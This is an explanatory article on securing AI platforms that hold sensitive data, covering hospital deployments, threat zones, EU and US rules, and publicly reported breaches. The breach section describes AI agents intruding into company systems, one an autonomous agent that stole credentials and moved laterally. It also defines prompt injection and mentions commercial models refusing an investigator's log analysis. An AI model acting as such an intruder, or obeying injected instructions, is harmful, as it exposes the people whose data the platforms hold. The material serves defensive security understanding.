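# Security engineering for AI platforms that handle sensitive data

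## What does an AI platform consist of, and what in it has to be protected?

An AI platform is the hardware, software, data stores and staff that train an artificial intelligence model or run it for users. Many platforms handle sensitive data, meaning data whose disclosure or alteration would seriously harm people, firms or states, such as medical records, bank transactions, government files and trade secrets. Security engineering means designing such a system to keep three properties, both under attack and when something breaks. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and programs can read something. Integrity means that nobody can change it without authority. Availability means that people can use it when they need to.

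Hospitals are good examples because several have published unusually full accounts of what they built. The record of a patient's week on a ward could pass through eight stages: collection, storage, fine-tuning, checkpoint, retrieval index, prompt, answer and log. No hospital described here uses all eight.

### One patient's record

Doctors and nurses type notes, orders and results into the hospital's electronic record system, and this data is soon copied elsewhere. *EHR-MCP* (2025) reports that Keio University Hospital in Tokyo synchronises its record system daily with a data warehouse, a separate database for analysis. Stanford Health Care also began with a database that updated overnight, but its clinicians needed current data, so the engineers switched to fetching records live through FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data, according to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe,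 Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025).

Before a model can use the text, software splits it into tokens, fragments of a few characters each, and gives each token a number. In a random sample of 1,000 Stanford patients, *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) found that deleting repeated text removed a mean of 220,167 tokens per patient, or 47.3% of the chart. This implies that the average chart had roughly 465,000 tokens before the deletion.

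From here the record can be used to train the model or be included in a question to it. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for multiplying them with the numbers that represent the input. In training, a program repeatedly feeds in a stretch of text, computes the model's prediction of the next token, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Lang1, a family of models trained at the New York hospital group NYU Langone Health on a mix of 80 billion tokens of patient notes and 627 billion tokens from the internet. The team then fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on examples of one task. To predict readmissions, the team used up to 362,259 discharge notes, each with a label for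 whether the patient came back within 30 days.

The hospital had a practical reason to put so many records into a model. Once fine-tuned, the version of Lang1 with one billion weights beat general models up to 671 times its size that had not been fine-tuned, on all five of the study's prediction tasks. But the weights themselves may then contain sensitive data. *Learning to Diagnose Privately* warns that even after staff remove names from radiology reports, a model may memorise device identifiers, medication names or distinctive patterns that an outsider could match with other data. Training also creates more files to protect. Jiang and colleagues saved checkpoints during training, each a complete copy of the weights at that moment.

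Many platforms retrieve information for the model from documents instead of changing its weights, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Software splits the documents into passages and turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A vector database stores these lists as an index. When a user asks a question, the database finds the passages closest to it in meaning, and the software adds them to the question. The index is therefore also derived from the record, and the hospital has to protect it too.

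A platform can work without a vector index. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes such a platform at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, where the model searches 7,954 plain files by matching words and opens the ones it selects. It answered 97.2% of test questions correctly this way, against 81.3% when it received only the ten best hits from a single search. That single search also matched words, so the result does not show whether word matching works better than embeddings. The files hold guidelines, fee schedules and manuals, but no patient records.

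Inference is running a trained model to get an answer, and the prompt is the text that goes in. Stanford's system, ChatEHR, puts the patient's record straight into the prompt. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* gives twenty million tokens as the upper limit. Few models could take that in one piece. The one at Hokkaido accepts 262,144 tokens at a time, which is less than an average Stanford chart. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) explains that ChatEHR splits records that are too long into chunks and processes them in parallel. Hospitals differ considerably in where they send the prompt. Keio sends it through an encrypted tunnel to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on Microsoft's Azure cloud. University Hospital Bonn in Germany keeps it on a server in its own data centre, which Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026) set up for that purpose in *Secure On-Premise Deployment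 of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*.

Inference leaves a less obvious trace of the data in the server's key-value cache (these "keys" have nothing to do with encryption). To produce each new token, the model has to relate it to all the tokens before it, and the cache stores intermediate results so that the server doesn't have to recompute them each time, which would be slow. Hokkaido's cache has room for 695,195 tokens, about one and a half average Stanford charts. The storage company NetApp documents how to move a cache that outgrows the fast memory to ordinary memory, a local disk or shared storage, where entries can remain for reuse as long as there is space. Data derived from a patient's chart may therefore stay on a disk long after the doctor has read the answer. The chip maker NVIDIA offers a platform that keeps the cache on solid-state drives and encrypts it.

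The answer is as private as the record, and it may be wrong. Shah and colleagues estimate that a ChatEHR summary contains on average 0.73 statements with no support in the record and 1.60 that contradict it. If a doctor pastes a faulty summary into the chart, the record loses integrity without any attacker being involved, and later prompts will include the error.

The last part of the platform is the log. Stanford's staff opened 23,000 ChatEHR sessions in the first three months, and the hospital analyses the session logs to learn what people ask and how often the model errs. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports four pilots of a logging system, the largest of which produced 2,914,264 entries about 791,319 patients. Such entries may hold patients' identities, the model's outputs and traces of how clinicians behave, and they can help an attacker work out whose data trained the model.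 Bonn's data protection officer limited chat storage to 30 days, and Bonn's works council agreed to the system only on condition that nobody would collect usage statistics to monitor employees.

### The four zones

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides the data center's computing environment into four zones. It leaves the building, its power and its cooling to separate work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidance for federal agencies, published the paper as a draft on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September.

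The computing zone contains the servers that prepare data, train models and run inference. The data storage zone holds raw files, training sets, checkpoints and databases. Users and administrators log in through the access zone, which also receives outside data and returns answers. In the management zone, administrators schedule jobs, control identities, collect logs and look for intruders. A patient's record is stored in the data storage zone, is processed as tokens in the computing zone, passes through the access zone in prompts and answers, and leaves traces in the management zone's logs.

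These zones are defined by function, so one machine can host several. Bonn runs its whole platform on a single server and separates the parts with network rules. One segment accepts traffic only from the hospital's intranet. The model runs in a second segment with no route to the outside. An optional third segment allows narrow exceptions, such as checking a login against the hospital's staff directory.

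Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centres with supercomputers, which have long had fast networks and thousands of processors working in parallel. AI data centres differ more from an ordinary data centre that runs a hospital's email and billing, starting with their accelerators, chips such as graphics processors that do the multiplications for training and inference. Operators pack these chips densely and attach very fast memory, which holds weights and prompts while the chips use them. Monitoring of the chips is often limited. At large sites, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed server can halt a training run of several weeks. Operators therefore save checkpoints often, which creates more copies of the weights to protect.

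The accelerators constantly exchange results over networks that let one machine read or write another's memory directly. This saves time because each transfer bypasses the other machine's operating system, but it leaves security software that relies on that operating system with little to inspect. The speed can also help a thief. Guo and Tomlinson note how quickly an insider could move very large volumes of data out.

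Large AI sites typically use object storage instead of folders. It keeps each item, such as a scan, video or backup, under a unique identifier and supports just two basic operations, put and get. Object storage can grow very large at low cost, but it also keeps so much data in one place that a single careless permission can expose far more than the contents of one folder.

The AI gateway is a program that receives every request, passes it to a suitable model, counts tokens, limits how much each user can ask, filters content and logs the exchange. A conventional gateway can check whether a user may open a particular record, but prompts are longer and more general than such requests, and Guo and Tomlinson consider the usual checks often inadequate for them. Stanford sends all its model traffic through its own single gateway, whichever company supplies the model. This lets the hospital authorise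 and monitor all requests in one place, but it also makes the gateway an attractive target for intruders.

### What each asset can lose

Guo and Tomlinson call for separate security requirements for raw data, intermediate data and models. The research organisation RAND's list of baseline controls also covers the protection of computing power and staff with privileged access. Prompts, outputs, logs and the secret keys that give access to everything else also need protection, as the route of the patient's record shows.

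| Asset | Loss of confidentiality | Loss of integrity | Loss of availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data: records, scans, transactions | Private facts get out, and nobody can recall them | Staff act on false facts, and models learn them | Care or business stalls |
| Derived data: training files, embeddings, key-value cache | Private facts leak from copies that few people think of as records | Searches return the wrong passages; planted examples skew training | Staff can usually rebuild it, at a cost in time and computing |
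| Weights and checkpoints | A thief can run the model and may extract training data from it | Every user gets answers from a sabotaged model | The service stops; a training run may lose weeks of work |
| Prompts and outputs | Outsiders learn who asked what about whom | A doctor reads an answer that someone has changed | Staff return to manual work |
| Keys and passwords | Whatever they protect lies open | An attacker's key passes for a genuine one | Nobody can decrypt the data, perhaps ever again |
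| Logs | Patients' details and staff habits come out | An intruder erases the evidence | Investigators cannot reconstruct an attack |

How much each entry matters depends on the platform. Hokkaido runs Kimi K2.6, a model with about a trillion weights that its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, lets anyone download. A thief would gain nothing from the 595 gigabytes of weight files on the hospital's server, but tampering with them could do real harm. If the hospital fine-tuned the model on patient notes, the new weights would have to be kept secret as well as protected from tampering.

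Some losses are particular to AI platforms. A defective chip can return a wrong result without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. This can damage a model or an answer even when no one is attacking. Prompts designed to demand as much computation as possible threaten availability, since a modest number of them can slow the service for everyone.

Protecting one property can also make it harder to protect another. RAND recommends log backups that nobody can alter, while Bonn has to delete chats after 30 days. A platform can do both if it stores the security record of who did what and when separately from the text of the conversations, but its designers have to plan for that from the start.

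### Three parties with reasons for distrust

Least privilege and encryption are two ideas from ordinary security that recur throughout the subject. The principle of least privilege gives each person and program only the access that the task requires. Encryption scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it. Encryption at rest protects data on a disk, and encryption in transit protects data as it crosses a network. Encryption in use would protect data while a processor is working on it, but it is harder to achieve.

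*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that inference multiplies the input with the weights, so the machine needs the unencrypted values of both. Mathematical methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but in 2025 they were not mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference. Without further protection, whoever controls the machine can therefore read the prompt, the answer and the model.

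This gives three parties conflicting interests. Users want to hide their data from the model's owner and from the operator of the machines. The model's owner wants to hide the weights from users and the operator. The operator has to run other people's software without being sure that it is harmless. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* calls this the "Trust Dilemma", and Guo and Tomlinson adopt the term. The problem follows from the arithmetic of inference, though NVIDIA sells hardware as the remedy and so has an interest in making the problem look large.

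The conflict between the parties depends on who owns the data, the model and the machines. At Keio, the hospital owns the data, OpenAI owns the model and Microsoft owns the machines. Bonn and Hokkaido avoid most of the conflict because each runs a freely available model on its own server. But Nowak and colleagues point out that a local platform still depends on open-source components, packaged software and code for loading models, any of which may contain a flaw or a hidden attack, and that a simple configuration mistake can also leak data.

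The hospital acts as the data owner on behalf of the patient, who is not one of the three. When the hospital rents both the model and the machines, it has to rely on contracts, audits, or hardware that blocks the operator's access to the data.

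## What do laws and standards require when the stakes are high?

When a hospital rents a model, it relies on contracts and audits that take much of their content from laws and published standards. The more demanding rules apply to systems with either of two official labels, which are easily confused. EU law labels an AI system high-risk based on its purpose, if it has a listed use that can harm health, safety or fundamental rights. In US federal practice, a system is high-impact if a security failure would have severe or catastrophic effects.

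### High-risk and high-impact

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. A system can be high-risk because of its use. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives recruitment, credit assessment, education and critical infrastructure as examples. It can also be high-risk because it is a medical device or another regulated product that needs outside assessment, or a safety component of such a product.

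The US label comes from FIPS 199, a standard that NIST published in 2004 for federal agencies. An agency rates each system three times, for a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability. The rating is low if the loss would have a limited effect, moderate if the effect would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. The system as a whole then gets the highest of its ratings:

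impact level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

The two labels can differ widely for the same kind of software. The EU classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk, because a bad system can unfairly shut people out of work. NIST (2026) uses such software as an example in a draft outline of security guidance for AI, and assumes a moderate impact. That is reasonable, since a leak of ten thousand CVs would do serious harm but would seldom be catastrophic.

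A system that the AI Act does not class as high-risk may also need a high security rating. The Act counts credit scoring of individuals as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, as the leasing association Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). If a fraud detector at a national benefits agency failed and blocked every payment for a week, the effects could well be severe, and the agency might rate the system high for availability alone.

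### What Article 15 asks for

Article 15 of the AI Act contains the cybersecurity duty for high-risk systems. It falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. A hospital that builds a high-risk system for its own wards is therefore a provider too. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, names five problems particular to AI:

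- data poisoning, in which someone manipulates the training data;
- model poisoning, in which someone tampers with ready-made components used in training;
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err;
- confidentiality attacks, such as extracting training data or weights;
- flaws in the model itself.

Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of these. The article requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" but gives engineers little specific guidance. It does not prescribe an encryption method, a password rule or a retention period for logs.

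The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are working out the detail in a draft standard, prEN 18282. The May 2026 version, *Artificial intelligence* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), covers the five problems one by one and groups the measures for each under the same five verbs. It also has a clause on generative AI and defines prompt injection, which Article 15 does not mention, as text in a model's input that makes the model follow an outsider's instructions. The attacker may type the text directly or hide it in a document or web page that the model reads later. Providers would have to test for poisoning, adversarial inputs and leaks, and keep records of the results.

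The draft standard, prEN 18282, has two limits. First, it does not cover conventional cybersecurity, so a provider could follow every clause and still run the model on a server whose administrator password has been stolen. The Act is broader. Under one of its recitals, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers should also take the underlying computing infrastructure into account as appropriate. Proof of compliance with prEN 18282 would therefore not show that conventional security controls work. Second, if a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use a different measure and justify it in the documentation. This is sensible while the techniques are immature, but it means that two systems with certificates of conformity may have quite different protection.

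National standards bodies could comment on the draft until 30 July 2026, according to Danish Standards. A formal vote normally follows, but CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an exceptional procedure that lets AI standards skip this vote if the consultation goes well. In that case, the drafters address the comments only in the next version. After publication, the European Commission still has to accept a standard before providers can use it to show that they meet the law.

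Some providers will be able to comply with Article 15 of the AI Act on cybersecurity without following prEN 18282. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for almost all products with digital parts sold in the EU. An AI system that meets those requirements also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them.

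### The new dates

High-risk systems were supposed to comply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed the deadline. Stand-alone systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, now have until 2 December 2027. Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The legislators' reasons included late standards and the late appointment of national authorities.

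A vendor that lawfully puts a system on the market before the postponed deadline can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting Article 15. A credit-scoring system launched in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years. The exemption ends if the design changes significantly, so how long it lasts will depend largely on whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

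The regulation also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product law already gives equal or better protection. In those cases, the Commission can limit the AI Act's own requirements, including Article 15. Makers of AI medical devices won't know until then exactly which security rules they face.

### The largest general-purpose models

Article 55 sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models, whose failures could spread across the EU market. These providers must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the new regulation did not postpone it. The Commission gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of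 the Code of Practice*, 2025).

The law does not define "adequate", but providers can address this by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025. A signatory sets a Security Goal, which states which attackers it means to withstand, and chooses measures to meet it. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, points out that these measures have to cover physical security and insider threats as well as hacking.

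The signatory then describes all this in a Model Report and explains how the measures meet the goal. The code cites RAND's study of model weights, with its five security levels, as guidance for that explanation. The signatory must justify any substitute for a measure listed in the code and attach any available reports by outside security reviewers. The EU's AI Office receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if the office agrees. For a signatory's most capable models, the office normally gets an update at least every six months.

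This arrangement gives a regulator much more to examine than Article 55 alone would. But a hospital choosing a model may see none of the report, which goes in full to the AI Office. Companies that do not sign have to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

### How the US catalogue works

US federal rules take almost the opposite approach to Article 15 and begin with a very long list of controls, which are specific technical or organisational safeguards that someone can check. The list, NIST's Special Publication 800-53, contains more than a thousand controls and refinements of controls, including AC-6, least privilege.

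No system needs all of the controls. A companion volume, SP 800-53B, sets a baseline for each FIPS 199 impact level. Its 2020 edition has 287 entries for moderate impact and 370 for high. The operator then tailors the baseline by adding or removing controls and filling in blanks, such as how often to scan for weaknesses. An overlay is a set of changes that adapts the catalogue to one kind of system, so that operators don't each have to work them out.

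In 2025, NIST began a project called COSAiS to write overlays for AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that it chose this approach because AI runs on ordinary computing infrastructure, which many organisations already protect with the SP 800-53 controls. The project covers five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the developers of models. Its name changed to COSIS in October 2026 because an executive order had told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

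The January 2026 outline shows how the overlays will work. NIST starts from its own taxonomy of attacks on AI, matches each attack with controls, sets aside the controls an organisation should already have, and adapts the rest. For example, the outline extends least privilege, the rule that users get only the access they need, from people to models and the automated pipelines that feed them. It also adds SC-7(10), a control that is in none of the three standard baselines and guards against exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data or weights out of the platform. Other candidates are filtering a model's outputs, tracing where components came from, and differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a computation reveals.

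All of this guidance assumes a moderate-impact system with the moderate baseline already in place. NIST has asked for comments on that assumption and intends to revisit it. For now, operators of high-impact systems have to do the most work themselves. They can start from the high baseline and add the overlay, but they then have to decide whether advice written for moderate systems is strict enough. For example, the outline does not specify how quickly a high-impact platform should react when someone alters a model file, or whether it may shut the service down automatically.

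Its two examples, a system that predicts machine failures from sensor data and one that screens job applicants, also differ from the hospital cases described earlier. A separate volume covers generative AI. NIST planned to publish drafts of the general and predictive volumes by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027, resources permitting. On 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed the January outline as the latest overlay text.

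NIST is also drafting a broader, less specific Cyber AI Profile. It builds on the agency's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide that organises security work under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. According to the law firm Covington's summary of the December 2025 preliminary draft, the profile lists considerations under each heading for securing AI systems, using AI in defence and resisting attackers who use AI, with priorities from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational). For example, an organisation might give each AI system its own identity and credentials, keep an inventory of models, keys and agents, and restrict the code that agents can run. The profile can help managers decide what to do first, but engineers still need the catalogue to find out how to do it.

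### Government clouds

Agencies that use commercial cloud services rely on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving them. Its High baseline adds requirements to the high baseline of SP 800-53, and an independent assessor tests the service against the full set. Since 2025, the programme has been overhauling its approval process to use more automated evidence and less paperwork.

The Defense Department also uses its own Impact Levels, which are separate from the impact levels in FIPS 199. Level 5 covers sensitive unclassified information that needs extra protection, including data from unclassified national security systems. Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret, which must stay on infrastructure separate from the public internet.

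A cloud company's approval covers a defined list of services. A model the company launched last month may not be on the list, even if it runs in the same building as approved services. An agency has to check that both the model service and any outside tool it sends data to are approved.

### Medical and personal data

In the US, the Security Rule under the health privacy law HIPAA requires hospitals, insurers and the contractors who handle patient data for them to analyse their risks and put administrative, physical and technical safeguards in place. Some specifications, including encryption, are "addressable", meaning that an organisation can choose a reasonable alternative if it documents why. In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing most of this latitude and requiring encryption and multi-factor login, with few exceptions. In its commentary, the department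 also interpreted the rule as covering patient data in AI training sets and prediction models. Platform designers should check whether the proposal has become final before relying on an alternative to encryption.

In the EU, Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to anyone who processes personal data, whether or not they use AI. It requires security appropriate to the risk, which can include encryption, replacing names with codes, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular tests of the safeguards. The postponement of the AI Act doesn't change this duty, so a European hospital whose diagnostic system has until 2028 to meet Article 15 of that act must still protect the patient data in the system today. Lawyers still dispute whether the weights of a model trained on such data are personal data.

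The 2026 regulation adds an exception that lets developers and users of AI process especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to find and correct bias if other data would not be enough. The security conditions are strict: they must restrict and document access, prevent other parties from accessing the data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. An engineer could turn these conditions into controls almost word for word, which is rare in the AI Act.

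### Who checks?

Under the AI Act, a provider must complete a conformity assessment before putting a high-risk system on the market. For most stand-alone systems, the provider does this itself. Among the listed uses, the European Union currently provides for outside assessors, known as notified bodies, only for biometric systems such as face recognition. The vendor of a recruitment or credit-scoring system checks its own compliance with Article 15, and the authorities can examine it afterwards.

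Regulated products face more scrutiny because the AI assessment becomes part of the assessment that product law already requires. For many medical devices, a notified body carries out this assessment. Assessors already approved under product law can also examine the AI requirements, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Manufacturers can avoid outside assessment if product law allows it and they apply harmonised standards that cover all the AI requirements. Finishing the draft standard prEN 18282 would help these manufacturers avoid the cost of outside assessment.

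The AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can inspect premises and records, and it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on companies that refuse to cooperate.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve leading AI companies on 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

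In the study's model of a good policy, each level of danger requires a matching level of protection, including containment, which means security against the model's theft or escape. A company would state in advance which model capabilities would make stronger security mandatory and how strong that security must be. The published policies fall well short of this. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many thresholds use words such as "severe" without any measurable definition. An auditor could hardly determine whether a company had kept such a promise. This has legal consequences in California, where a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

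The low percentages need caution. Stelling and colleagues scored documents, so a company with strong security but a terse policy scores badly. The criteria also come from earlier work by one of the study's researchers, and they judge a young industry by the practices of much older ones. The finding about vague thresholds is more reliable than any single score, because readers can check it against the policies themselves.

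### Can rules keep up with attackers?

Critics of compliance can point out that the rules lag behind the technology. Legislators settled Article 15's list of attacks in 2024, but the first providers don't have to address it until December 2027, and designs that reach the market before then may be exempt. Hospitals already run language models on patient charts, while NIST's most advanced overlay text covers predictive AI. A platform could meet every requirement on time and still be vulnerable to an attack that became common after the rules were drafted.

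Common baselines are still useful. Much of an AI platform is ordinary computing, and advice about access rights, backups and logs goes out of date slowly. A hospital that can't inspect its supplier's data centre can write a published list of controls into the contract and have an auditor check them. Agreement alone might also strengthen safety policies. In the study of those policies, a company that adopted its peers' best commitments would score 54%, three times the median. Most of that improvement would need no new invention, since some competitor has already made each promise.

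The EU tried to get both benefits by putting broad goals in the law and changeable details in standards, but the standards came late and delayed the law. Operators of high-impact platforms don't have to wait. They can already use the high baseline, add the AI controls named in the draft overlay, and test for the attacks described in the draft European standard.

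## How have AI platforms been breached so far?

Most publicly known breaches of AI companies began with an ordinary weakness, such as a storage link that granted too much access, a database without a password or a flaw in a supplier's software. In most of the cases below, the intruder reached data or accounts without tricking a model. Some attacks hide malicious code in packages that developers install. Others exploit the AI itself. Rivals have copied models by collecting their answers, and the EchoLeak flaw could make Microsoft's office assistant leak documents.

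### Data left in the open

In an early case of this kind, Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of data when they published a link for downloading their image-recognition models. The link contained an access token, a string of characters that grants certain rights to whoever holds it. The security company Wiz (2023), in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, found that this token opened the whole storage account. The exposed data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

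The token also let visitors change and delete files, so an attacker could have sabotaged the models that other people were downloading. Microsoft cancelled the token within two days of Wiz's report and said that the link had exposed no customer data. The token violated the principle of least privilege. It was valid until 2051, but read-only access to one folder for a few weeks would have been enough.

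In January 2025, Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including secret keys and users' chats. DeepSeek secured the database soon after Wiz contacted the company. Wiz deliberately examined no more than it needed to, so we can't tell from its report how much else an intruder could have reached. The missing login was the basic failure, but the logs also contained far more than engineers need to keep a service running.

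Anthropic accidentally exposed internal material twice in 2026, according to the marketing blog Digital Applied. It left nearly 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible, including some that described an unreleased model. It also shipped its coding tool, Claude Code, with a file that let anyone recover 512,000 lines of its source code. Copies spread within hours. The code included the tool's permission checks, and reading them could help an attacker look for ways around them. The usual safeguard against this kind of leak is to check a release's contents automatically before publishing it.

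### Entry through a supplier

In November 2025, an intruder copied data from Mixpanel, a company OpenAI paid to measure use of its developer website. The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers of OpenAI API customers. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and said that the intruder had not reached OpenAI's systems and that chats, passwords, API keys and payment details were safe.

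An attacker could use the stolen details to write a convincing fake email to a developer whose account might hold a hospital's or a bank's data. OpenAI could have reduced the damage by sending Mixpanel less data, since counting page views doesn't require customers' names.

A year later, the security startup Cathedral ran AI agents against Anthropic under a programme that invites researchers to look for flaws. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps using software tools.) Cathedral reported that its agents got in within 12 hours through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. They reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and staff messages about advanced models (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

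Anthropic confirmed the entry but disputes how serious it was. It says the agents reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but no customer conversations, model answers, source code or weights. Its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It also accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral answers that it kept data access to a minimum, in line with good research practice.

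A Chinese summary of the *Washington Post*'s reporting, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), adds that the agents did reach some business contact details and basic account records of customers and partners. Anthropic says Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, Cathedral's 12-hour figure may leave out those failed attempts.

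Both companies have an interest in how the story is told. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that investors value Cathedral at $1.4 billion and that at least three federal agencies have hired it. Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the newspaper's request. He judged the problem real and hard to solve, but thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

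Nobody has named the software or the flaws, so outsiders can't tell which control failed. The agents evidently reached more through the suppliers' tools than those tools should have allowed. If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between its business systems and its models worked. That would be the most useful finding for other platforms, because keeping model weights separate from payroll software is much easier than buying payroll software without flaws.

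### A forum and a dataset as ways in

OpenAI had a similar breach in July 2026. Researchers at the security company Hacktron, working with Anthropic's Claude, combined two flaws to take over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, according to their post, quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). One flaw was in a forum. The other was in OpenAI's single sign-on, which lets people use one login for many services, according to Jungco's *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (2026).

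Deutscher (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* that the researchers, working as part of a bug-hunting programme, reached OpenAI's repository on GitHub, a site where companies store source code. Single sign-on can connect a seemingly minor system, such as a forum, to much more important ones. The relevant control is a barrier between the forum and those systems, such as a separate login or a fresh identity check before anyone opens internal code.

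The most detailed account of a breach is *Security incident disclosure* (2026) from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. The intrusion began with a dataset. The site's servers process uploaded datasets automatically, and two features of that process could be made to run code hidden in an upload. The intruder used them to take control of one processing server, collected passwords and keys there, and moved on to several internal groups of servers over a weekend.

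The intruder read a limited set of internal datasets and obtained several of the site's own credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets, and it checked that the software it distributes was clean. When it disclosed the breach on 16 July, it was still investigating whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

Two weeks after the intrusion, Hugging Face identified the intruder as an autonomous agent running on a combination of OpenAI's models. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, complains that OpenAI published far less about the incident than Hugging Face did. According to an excerpt in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's report includes about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of roughly 160 an hour.

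At least three controls were missing or too weak. The servers ran code from strangers' uploads without enough isolation. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* points out that several systems shared one credential with full administrator rights, so stealing it gave broad access. The alarm system was also too slow on weekends. Hugging Face has since changed it so that a serious alert reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day.

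Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log of the attack with commercial language models, but they refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own servers. The analysis took hours instead of days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company. Other platforms that rely on another company's model, such as a hospital's, could prepare for the same problem by installing a downloadable model in advance.

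### Are AI-assisted attacks new?

AI agents carried out both the intrusion at Hugging Face and Cathedral's test, and Claude helped Hacktron. Chowdhary also recalls Anthropic's November 2025 report that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) reports the agency's view that these attacks are faster, cheaper and more persistent but use no new methods. The agency believes that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

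The cases here largely fit that judgement, since an expert human intruder could also have exploited a shared administrator credential or a weak single sign-on. But an AI agent's persistence makes old mistakes more dangerous. A small flaw in an obscure forum may go unnoticed for years if an attacker has to pay skilled people by the day to look for it. An agent can search every forum, supplier and upload page cheaply, so a company has to follow good practice in all of them, which OpenAI and Anthropic failed to do despite their large security budgets.

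An intruder's speed matters most for detection. An intruder who takes 160 actions an hour may have taken thousands by the time the security team reads the weekend's alerts on Monday morning.

### An alleged insider

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's staff found a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television about two days earlier, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

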